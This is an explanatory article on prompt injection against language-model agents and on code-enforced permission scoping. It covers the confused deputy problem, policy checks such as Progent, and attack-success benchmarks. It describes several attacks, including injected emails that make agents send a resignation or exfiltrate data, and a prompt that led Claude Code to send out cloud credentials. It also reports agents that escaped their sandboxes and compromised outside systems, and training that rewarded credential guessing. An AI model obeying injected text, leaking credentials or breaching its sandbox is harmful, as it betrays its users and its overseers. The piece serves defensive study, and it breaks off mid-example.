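# Limits of code-enforced permissions for language-model agents under prompt injection

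## What are prompt injection and code-enforced permission scoping?

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, using each result to determine the next step. The tools might search a mailbox, run a program or fetch a web page. Prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow an attacker's instructions. It usually leads to a bad answer in a chatbot, but it can make an agent send a payment or leak a password. Permission scoping limits an agent to the tools, data, destinations and time that its task needs. It is code-enforced when ordinary program code outside the model applies the limits, so that they hold whatever the model outputs.

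This defence treats the model as a part that may fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several American universities, compares the model to a program running under an operating system. The operating system checks the program's requests, so it doesn't need to trust the program. The researchers accept that training makes models harder to fool, but they doubt that training alone will stop a persistent attacker, largely because of how an agent receives its information.

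### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text, so a separate program, the host, does everything else. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes the steps. The host sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, with a description of what each tool does and what arguments it takes. The model replies with prose or with a tool call, a structured request that contains a tool name and arguments. If the reply is a tool call, the host runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

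Every action the model requests goes through the host, so the host can refuse it. The problem arises when the host returns a result, because the result enters the model's context (everything the model reads before producing its next output) as text alongside the user's request. Anthropic's interface puts the result inside a user message. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide tells developers to send the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's call and the tool's output back together.

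Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise this morning's inbox. The host has given the agent a tool that reads messages and another that fetches web pages, because newsletters often link to the articles they announce. The agent calls the reading tool, and the host returns forty messages. The context now holds one line from the user and forty messages from other people, some of them strangers. If one of those messages contains an instruction and the model follows it, the attacker can use both tools. The fetching tool can leak the user's data, because a request for a web page also sends data to whoever runs the site.

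### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A direct injection arrives in the user's own message, as when a customer writes to a shop's chatbot to override the shop's rules. An indirect injection arrives in content that the agent reads. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter has a model score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, which the model does. The inbox agent faces the same danger because anyone who knows the address can send it an injection, even though its user is honest.

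Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Prompt injection may therefore never go away the way SQL injection largely has.

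Model developers use tags to mark which text in the context comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself, and they train the model to learn from tool output without obeying it. To study how the model represents these tags internally, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, took neutral passages of web text and wrapped each passage in each of five role tags in turn. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical across tags, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect. They applied it to a conversation about gardening in the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. On average, the classifier assigned the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning, and 83% when every tag was removed. When the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's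 message, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

Text that sounds like a certain speaker leaves nearly the same trace in the model's activations as text tagged as that speaker's, and when style and tag conflict, style has the stronger effect. Ye and colleagues found the pattern in other models too, where text in a user's style registered mainly as user text even inside a tool result. A classifier of this kind shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model acts on it. However, the degree of confusion also predicted how often injected instructions succeeded, which strengthens the case for this explanation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

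A model trained to ignore every instruction in a tool result would make a poor agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) observes that agents learn how to use a tool from its documentation, which consists of outside instructions. An agent summarising an entry in a software project's issue tracker may find that it depends on another entry and should read that one too. Similarly, an agent reading email has good reason to fetch a linked page if a colleague's note says the agenda is there. Such text differs from an attack in who wrote it and how far it changes the task, and the wording need not reveal either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that false data can still corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the model follows no outside instruction.

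### The confused deputy

Computer security called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before there were language-model agents. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

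It is hard to say what the compiler should have done differently. It couldn't reasonably reject every file outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. A check for the billing file by name would have missed other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update it whenever a new one appeared. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its licence, and no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.

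The compiler was vulnerable because it relied on ambient authority. Under this arrangement, a program names an object and an operation, and the system grants the request using rights the program always carries. The alternative is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular object. A capability both identifies the object and authorises its use. Under Hardy's solution, the compiler holds one capability for the statistics file and receives another from the user for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler, and so cannot begin the attack.

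An agent with its user's full access is in the same position as the compiler. The host typically logs in to the mail service with the user's credential, a secret such as a password or token that gives its holder access. The service then honours any request the agent makes. The user's request and the stranger's email both influence the agent's calls, and the agent makes every call with the user's authority.

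The confused deputy problem has a narrow and a wide version, which need different fixes. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the narrow one. Let R be the set of permitted (subject, resource) pairs. A confused deputy attack occurs when an action reaches a resource for which (user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R. For example, an employee who may not open the salary database asks the company's agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up with its own rights. Checking each request against the employee's permissions prevents this. The same check doesn't stop malicious instructions emailed to a user whose agent reads the inbox, because the user is allowed to access the mail. The sender is the one without permission, and the definition doesn't include the sender. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) covers this case by using the term for any use of the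 agent's authority that was not intended, even if the agent is authorised. An agent that reads strangers' text therefore needs narrower limits than its user's own rights.

David C passes on a rule of thumb for how far to narrow an agent's permissions, from an exchange between Simon Willison, who popularised the term prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger has no right to use the inbox owner's tools, so an agent that has read a stranger's message should not have access to privileged tools. An older and more general principle is least privilege, which holds that a program should run with only the privileges its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also recommend that a system refuse access unless something expressly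 permits it. If a designer forgets an item, somebody will notice the resulting refusal, whereas the opposite default would leave an opening that nobody sees. The same reasoning favours an allowlist, which names the permitted items and refuses everything else, over a list of forbidden items.

It is hard to know in advance which permissions an agent will need. A phone app does a fairly fixed set of things, so its developer can declare its permissions ahead of time. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with an agent told to comment on one numbered issue in a tracker. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box, but nobody could have known that before the user typed the request, and the next request will need different permissions.

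Capabilities are only a partial solution for agents. The compiler's programmers could decide once, in code, which capability each write would use, but an agent's model makes that choice at every step, after processing text that an attacker may have written. If the agent has separate capabilities for the mailbox and the web, an injected instruction can still lead it to use them together. For this reason, David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what it can do when confused.

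### Three kinds of limit

Suppose the inbox agent's developer wants to stop it from sending the contents of messages to outsiders. The easiest measure is to add a sentence to the prompt forbidding it. The model reads that sentence in the same context as the attacker's text, and both can influence its output. It may well follow the developer's instruction nearly every time, but this isn't guaranteed.

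A second model can review each call before the host carries it out. This is an improvement because the reviewer can assess meaning. For example, it may flag a request for a web page as unrelated to summarising mail. But the reviewer is also a language model, and it usually reads material that the attacker has influenced. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. That rate would be respectable against random faults, but an attacker can search for the inputs that make up the remaining 1%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that attacks optimised separately against a model and its guard can be combined to get past both, and that no one can prove a model will consistently implement the intended rules, because there is no formal statement of what it should allow given what has happened so far.

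The remaining option is a rule in code. The host checks the tool name and arguments against a policy, the set of rules that defines which calls it may carry out. For the inbox agent, the policy might permit reading messages received today and fetching pages from six named sites. An instruction hidden in an email can change which call the model makes, but not how the host checks it. An engineer can also explain a refusal by pointing to a line in the policy and, if enforcement works correctly, can shorten the list of sites without allowing any call that was previously refused.

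Permissions enforced in code are blunt. A person can follow the instruction "Do not share sensitive data", but code cannot apply it until somebody specifies which data are sensitive and what counts as sharing. A rule that allows access to only six sites is easy to enforce, but it may block an article the user wanted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore leaves interpretation and planning to models and requires only that protected actions also be authorised by something independent of the models.

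### What a rule in code needs in order to hold

The code that checks each request against the policy is called a runtime monitor, or a reference monitor in older security literature. It can enforce the policy only if every request passes through it, a requirement known as complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder call this the main underpinning of a protection system. Their version applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. They are also suspicious of systems that save time by remembering earlier approvals, because the permissions may have changed since.

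A check inside the inbox agent's fetching tool provides complete mediation only while that tool is the agent's only route to the network. If the developer later adds a tool that runs arbitrary commands, those commands can connect to sites outside the list of six. A sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses running code can reach, checks connections at a lower level that both tools must go through. But the only information available at that level may be the destination address, which doesn't show whether the connection is needed for the summary.

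Indirect routes are easy to overlook. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an incident in which agents under internal training and evaluation at OpenAI ran in separate sandboxes with restricted network access. No outside attacker was involved. The agents could use a shared service that supplied software packages and could make outbound requests on their behalf. They reached the wider internet through it and went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The restriction on direct connections did not cover this route. The fix is to apply the same checks to shared services as to the agents.

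The model must also have no way to change the monitor or the policy. If the list of six sites is in a file that the agent can edit, an injected instruction can make the agent add a seventh. Saltzer and Schroeder describe how early shared computers dealt with the same threat. A hardware register fixed which part of memory a program could touch, only a supervisor program could load that register, and other hardware controlled who could act as the supervisor. These mechanisms protected themselves as well as the users' data. An agent's host must protect its policy, its code and any stored text it treats as trusted in the same way.

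Even then, the monitor enforces the policy as written. If one of the six permitted sites lets any visitor post text for others to read, the inbox agent can post a private message there without breaking a rule.

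## How do injected instructions try to obtain credentials, and how often do they succeed?

An attacker who gets text into an agent's context may want to steal a credential, by instructing the agent to read a password, key or token and send it somewhere the attacker can collect it. Or the attacker may want only the access a credential gives. For example, an agent that is already logged in to a mailbox can forward messages without the password ever appearing in its context. A measure that stops the theft of secrets may do nothing against this kind of misuse.

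### Stealing a secret and misusing access

To steal a credential, an attacker must get the agent to read it and then send it out, so blocking either step prevents the theft. A stolen key usually works from the attacker's own computer, where the limits on the agent don't apply, until it expires or its owner revokes it.

An attacker can misuse an agent's access without obtaining a credential. This requires only a tool call that the agent's existing access allows, and the misuse ends when the attacker loses influence over the agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from testing. Atlas is a web browser whose agent can click and type in sites where the user is logged in. OpenAI trained a second model to search for injections that work on this agent. That model could try each candidate on a simulated copy of the agent, read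 a trace of the copy's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack. One attack it found was an email placed in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply. The attack did not expose any credentials. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites that a task doesn't require.

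An attacker can sometimes get the same access without an injection. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw that the firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another installed extension could start one of the assistant's nine built-in tasks and make it read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar, because the assistant waited for a click but did not verify that a person had made it. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

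### Where credentials lie within reach

Coding agents are especially exposed to credential theft because many run on a developer's own machine with the developer's own rights. Developers often supply keys to programs through environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. A program normally passes these variables to any program it starts, so a command that the agent runs may inherit keys meant for the host. Keys are also commonly stored in configuration files. Cloud providers' command-line tools, for example, often keep them in a file in the user's home directory, and any program running as that user can usually read that file.

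A credential may also be in the context already. A user might paste in a key to get a connection working, or a tool might return a log that contains a token. The model can then copy the secret into the arguments of a tool call without opening any file, so a rule that restricts file access won't prevent the leak.

An agent can use a logged-in connection without seeing the credential behind it. A browser holds the proof that the user has signed in, and a host may do the same for a mail or calendar service. As long as the browser or host doesn't expose that proof, an injection can make the agent misuse the connection but cannot make it leak the credential. Some products extend this arrangement by storing credentials outside the agent's sandbox.

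A credential that an agent can reach is a risk even when nobody is attacking. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that some training environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials. The behaviour carried over to other computer-use environments. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs.

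### How the instructions arrive

According to OpenAI, a browsing agent may encounter hostile text in emails and their attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and ordinary web pages. Coding agents may also encounter it in software repositories. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and tracking work on it, can lead a coding agent to sensitive data. The agent reaches that data using the developer's permissions, as Hardy's compiler used its own permissions to reach the billing file.

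Tool results can carry injections even when the tool itself is sound. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a GitHub connector, which can pass every malware check and still load a project description that contains an attacker's instructions. Auditing a tool, for example by fixing its version and reading its source, helps protect against bad code in the tool but not against injections in the content it fetches. The operators of remote tools can also change them after the user has approved them.

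Agents increasingly keep notes, project instructions and the state of long-running tasks between sessions. The host reloads this material at the start of each run, so an injection that gets into it returns every time. Anthropic expects checks at the start of a session to become more common for this reason. It also warns about subordinate agents, which a main agent may have read untrusted text and report back. This can shield the main agent, but if the system trusts the report more than the raw text, an attacker gains by influencing the report.

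Messages from unrelated agents can have the same effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had a browsing task but no internet connection, and could open a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra opened the board nearly as often but engaged with it less, and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

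The user can be a channel too, by pasting in text that somebody else wrote.

### Sources and sinks

Defenders can identify what an attack needs to do harm, even though they can't list every hostile text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adapts source-sink analysis, an established method in software security. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. For the inbox agent, every incoming message is a source and the tool that fetches web pages is a sink. Stealing a credential also requires that the agent can access one, while misusing the agent's access requires only the source and a sink such as a payment tool.

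OpenAI illustrates the analysis with an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attacker's email looked like a follow-up to a meeting about staffing. Among plausible items of business, it claimed that the assistant was authorised to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in 50% of tests in which the user asked the assistant to do deep research on the day's emails and check every source about a new employee process. The email was the source, and the ability to submit data to an outside address was the sink. The stolen data was personal information rather than a credential, but an attacker could have used the same method to steal a key from the mailbox.

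That request probably helped the attacker, because it made an email about employees look relevant and told the agent to act on whatever it found. For this reason, OpenAI advises users to give specific instructions, though it accepts that doing so doesn't remove the risk. The false claim of authority also matters. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify more readily than Claude Opus 5 did, although the newer model did better on several other measures.

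According to OpenAI, the most effective attacks now resemble the deception that fraudsters use on people. Filters that sort incoming text into malicious and harmless usually miss these attacks, because they would have to recognise a lie, often without the facts needed to do so. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so a separate system caps the refunds. Similarly, when a link would send information from a ChatGPT conversation to a third party, the system blocks the link or shows the user what it would send.

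Sources and sinks are harder to separate than their names suggest, because some tools are both. The inbox agent's fetching tool is a sink, but it is also a source because it brings in text from web pages. The same is true of a shared document that the agent can read and edit. Removing every such tool would make the agent safe but leave it able to do very little.

### When the user pastes the attack

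Most defences against injection assume that the user's message is trustworthy. In February 2026, an internal exercise at Anthropic showed that this assumption can fail. A researcher asked an employee by email to run a prompt, as a colleague might. The employee gave the prompt to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on the user's machine. Most of the prompt described a routine task, but the set-up steps included an instruction to read the machine's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

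If the 25 attempts are treated as a random sample, the 24 successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to nearly 100% for this one prompt's success rate. The exercise doesn't show how often similar prompts would succeed, or how many employees would fall for the email.

Anthropic's model-level defences largely check whether an action fits what the user wants. This is a reasonable test for indirect injection, because the injected action usually doesn't match the user's request. In the February exercise, the request itself called for reading the credentials and sending them out, so there was no mismatch for a classifier to detect. Better separation of roles would not have helped either, because a model that could perfectly tell user text from tool output would have correctly labelled the attacker's prompt as user text. Dropping the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text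 would also have failed, because the system has no way to know that the employee was not the author. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing.

A model trained to refuse every request to send credentials would also refuse legitimate ones, because developers often have a good reason to have an agent log in to a cloud provider, which involves presenting a credential to an outside server. The legitimate request and the attack differ mainly in the destination. Anthropic concludes that only the environment offers a defence that holds here. The system can block the outgoing request or keep the credential file out of the agent's reach, and neither measure depends on what the user seems to intend.

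Staff later shared the working prompt in Slack, the company's chat system, and somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The prompt had been used as a direct injection, but those agents could now encounter it as an indirect one. The staff added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### How to read the success rates

Developers usually report how often an attack succeeds on one attempt and how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt in scenario i succeeds independently with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, and a benchmark averages this over its scenarios. An attack that rarely succeeds on one attempt can therefore become likely to succeed at least once if the attacker can keep trying.

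The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt in every scenario had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The lower measured rates suggest that attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never in others. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic later reported success rates of about 0.1% on single attempts and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker changes the attack in response to earlier results, on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark.

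The newest system cards use a different benchmark, which grew out of public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of the competitions in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* The team came from Gray Swan, several AI companies and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Participants wrote injections against leading models. Gray Swan then removed duplicates and selected about 1,800 attacks that tended to work on more than one model. The harmful goals include stealing private data, destroying data, compromising systems and making payments.

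On this benchmark, Anthropic reports attack success rates against Claude Fable 5.1 of 0.1% on one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within fifteen. The rates for Claude Opus 5 are 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Among the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison, the lowest rate within fifteen attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. OpenAI reports 8.5% within fifteen attempts for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' figures are not strictly comparable, because Astra ran with its safeguards on, while the Claude models ran without their safeguards specific to prompt injection. Both companies have since released newer models, including the one in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

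Success rates also vary by kind of work, which an average doesn't show. Within fifteen attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use.

### What changes when the attacker adapts

The attacks in that benchmark are fixed. Anthropic warns that fixed attacks can give false reassurance, so it also uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains by trial and error. In the coding test, Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan recently trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded in Anthropic's tests, with the models' extended reasoning on. The probes are classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

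| Model | Earlier Shade, no probes | Earlier Shade, probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

For Opus 5 without probes, the attack success rate rose from under 3% to over 90% when Gray Swan improved the attacker. Opus 5 had resisted the earlier attacker better than Fable 5.1 did, but the ranking changed with the stronger one. Because a success rate depends on both the model and the attacker, it can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. The probes helped considerably, but the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 with the probes on.

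These conditions favour the attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios it was later tested on, and a real attacker seldom knows the target so well or gets 200 tries unnoticed. Anthropic's safeguards also affect the results for Fable 5.1. When a classifier detects possible misuse for hacking, it hands the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Without probes, all of the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but the classifier may have diverted the more dangerous requests, and breaches through Opus 4.8 still affect people using the product.

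Attacks succeeded less often in other settings. Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 operating a graphical screen. In a browser test with 110 scenarios, attacks succeeded 2.64% of the time without safeguards and never with Anthropic's strongest set, which adds a classifier that can block tool calls. But the browser attacks were developed against Opus 4.7 and then reused, so their failure is weak evidence that the new safeguards would stop an attacker who targeted them directly.

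In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own safety rules). The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The defences included special prompts, extra training and filters for malicious text. All of them try to influence the model or detect the attack, and none restricts in code what the agent may do. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on such defences alone, but it didn't test permission scoping.

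OpenAI's own automated tests show that training can lower success rates much further against a known kind of attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time, and direct ones about 0.05%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks and 99.99% of direct ones, so 0.21% and 0.01% succeeded. The direct tests measure whether a user can override instructions from the developer or the system, so they don't cover the February exercise, where the pasted prompt didn't need to override any instructions.

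### Reports from real use

These percentages don't measure a given company's chance of suffering a breach, as TechRepublic points out about OpenAI's figures. That chance also depends on how many attackers try, what the agent can reach and which other controls are in place. There is much less public evidence about real attacks than about tests. OpenAI reports that the attacks it sees people develop against ChatGPT most often try to make the assistant send secret information from a conversation to a third party, and that the model refuses in most of the cases it knows of. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents through indirect prompt injection.

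Successful attacks may also be hard to count. Anthropic notes that when an injected instruction leads an agent to send data out through a permitted tool, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before they reach the model, though this slows the agent and misses some attacks.

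## How does a program check each tool call, and how much does that prevent?

A program can limit an agent's tool calls by leaving tools off the list that the host sends to the model and by checking each call the model makes. Both are straightforward with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. An agent that uses MCP asks a server which tools it offers and later sends its calls there. A proxy, a program that relays messages between the agent and the server, can shorten the list and refuse calls without any change to the model.

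### Removing tools from view

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared such a proxy with written instructions. It used descriptions of 507 tools for services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, each tagged with a domain such as payments, analytics or identity. In each of 200 tasks, the agent had a role in one domain but was pushed to use a tool from another. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer asks an analytics agent to issue an urgent refund. In others, the request for the forbidden operation is direct, implied or preceded by a harmless request. The model had 71 to 182 tools in view, from both its own domain and the forbidden one.

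The table shows how often three models chose a forbidden tool. For the middle set of results, the system prompt named every authorised tool and prohibited all others. For the last set, the proxy removed the forbidden tools from the tool list before the model received it.

| Model | All tools visible | All visible, with written list | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
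| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The written list helped every model, but by very different amounts. Llama did worse than Qwen without the list and far better with it. The gap with the list is too wide to be chance, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.8 to 7.7% for Llama and 30.5 to 43.9% for Qwen. A developer could not have predicted this from the models' behaviour without the list. Claims of special authority worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose the forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without the list and 22% with it.

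These rates probably overstate the danger for some models, because the main test forced the model to call a tool every time, even if it would otherwise have declined. Uppala also ran a test in which the model could decline, using 100 requests that the agent's authorised tools could not satisfy. With the written list in place, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of them, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. The hostile wording was in the task itself, not in content that a tool returned, so the study measures something closer to direct than to indirect injection.

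The zero in the last column follows from the design, so no experiment was needed to establish it. The proxy reads the agent's role from a signed token and returns only tools whose tags match that role. It then checks every call against the same tags, so a call to a hidden tool fails even if the model guesses the tool's name or picks it up from injected text. The second check is essential because, as Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) point out in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, hiding a tool is not enough if the agent can still call it.

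The zero includes only calls to tools outside the agent's role. If an attacker tricked a payments agent into refunding the wrong person, that call would not be counted, because refunds are part of the agent's role. The guarantee also depends on sound tokens and correct tags. Uppala does not cover attackers who steal the key that signs the tokens or plant malicious tool descriptions in the registry, or cases where the agent delegates to another agent with broader permissions.

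A shorter list also does not make the model choose well among the remaining tools. After filtering, Llama still called a tool 71% of the time on requests that no authorised tool could satisfy. On ordinary requests within the agent's role, Llama's success rate was 77.9% with the written list and 82.1% with filtering, while Qwen's was 60.7% with the written list and 48.6% with filtering. The proxy refused no authorised calls. It added about 1.5 milliseconds to a typical request for the tool list, whereas Uppala estimates that a written list of 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens to every prompt.

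*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports a similar effect when a developer divides the tools between two agents on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. Of 22,899 attacks, 649 succeeded against a single agent. The researchers replayed those 649 attacks on a pair of agents. The platform had not registered the email-sending tool for the first agent, so no injected wording could make that agent use it. Two attacks succeeded against the pair, and none did when the second agent received a few structured fields, such as sender, subject and summary, instead of the raw message.

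Removing whole tools helps little when a task needs a tool that can also do harm. The inbox agent has to fetch linked articles, so its host can't hide the fetching tool and can only restrict which pages the tool fetches.

### Rules over arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that checks the arguments of a call as well as the tool. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule applies to one tool, either allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, match text against a pattern, or combine several such tests. Checking a site against the inbox agent's list of six permitted sites would be one such condition.

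Progent decides whether to allow each tool call without using a language model. It takes the rules for that tool and checks those that forbid before those that allow, substituting the call's arguments into each rule's conditions. The first rule whose conditions hold determines the outcome. If no rule's conditions hold, Progent refuses the call, which is the default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

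When the program refuses a tool call, it can end the run, ask the user what to do, or return a message to the agent. Shi and colleagues return a message by default. It includes the reason for the refusal and an instruction to continue the user's task by other means, so the agent can still do legitimate work after the program blocks an attack.

Developers can build Progent into an agent's code or run it as a proxy. The proxy works with agents whose code the user can't change, but it doesn't check calls from built-in tools that bypass it.

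Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that has a model select the tools for a task in advance and removes the rest. That defence let more attacks through and completed fewer tasks than Progent. Because it had no rules on arguments, it could only block a tool completely, which interfered with the task, or allow every use of it, which left attacks possible.

### How the policy changes during a task

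Because each request needs different permissions, Progent has a language model draft the first policy from the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. The model hasn't read any outside content yet, so an indirect injection can't affect the draft. Shi and colleagues assume the user's request is honest. That would have been false in Anthropic's February exercise, where the attacker wrote the request that the employee pasted in.

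Some permissions become clear only once the work has started. After each tool call, Progent uses a language model to check whether the policy might need to change. The model is given the user's request and the call but not the result, so hostile text in the result can't influence this first decision. If a change seems necessary, the model is then given the result and writes a new policy. An injection could mislead it at this step, so Progent compares the new policy with the old one before applying it.

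Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. An update from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. Any other update is an expansion, even if it removes more permissions than it adds. The sets can be infinite, because an argument might be any text at all, so Progent can't compare them call by call. It turns the rules into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether such formulas can be true. For each tool t, let Φ(v) be true when the old policy allows a call to t with arguments v, and let Φ′(v) be the same for the new policy. The solver checks whether

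for all v, Φ′(v) ⇒ Φ(v).

A policy update is an expansion if the new policy allows at least one call that the old policy forbids. For example, if the old policy allows messages only to Alice and the new one allows messages to anyone, the update is an expansion because it newly allows a message to Bob. The reverse change is a narrowing.

Progent applies narrowings automatically and holds expansions for approval. Between approvals, the policies P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on therefore satisfy

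A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can't grow without approval. The proof is that every automatic update has passed the check, and a subset of a subset is also a subset of the original set. The property doesn't guarantee that the first policy was tight or that every call it allows is safe. Narrowing also has a possible drawback: if the model removes a permission that the task turns out to need, restoring it requires approval.

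### An example with email and Slack

Shi and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a user who asks an agent to carry out the actions listed in an email from alice@gmail.com.

1. The first policy, P₁, allows only a search for an email with that sender and subject. The agent runs the search and finds a to-do list, which calls for a summary of the user's recent emails and a post of that summary to the user's Slack.
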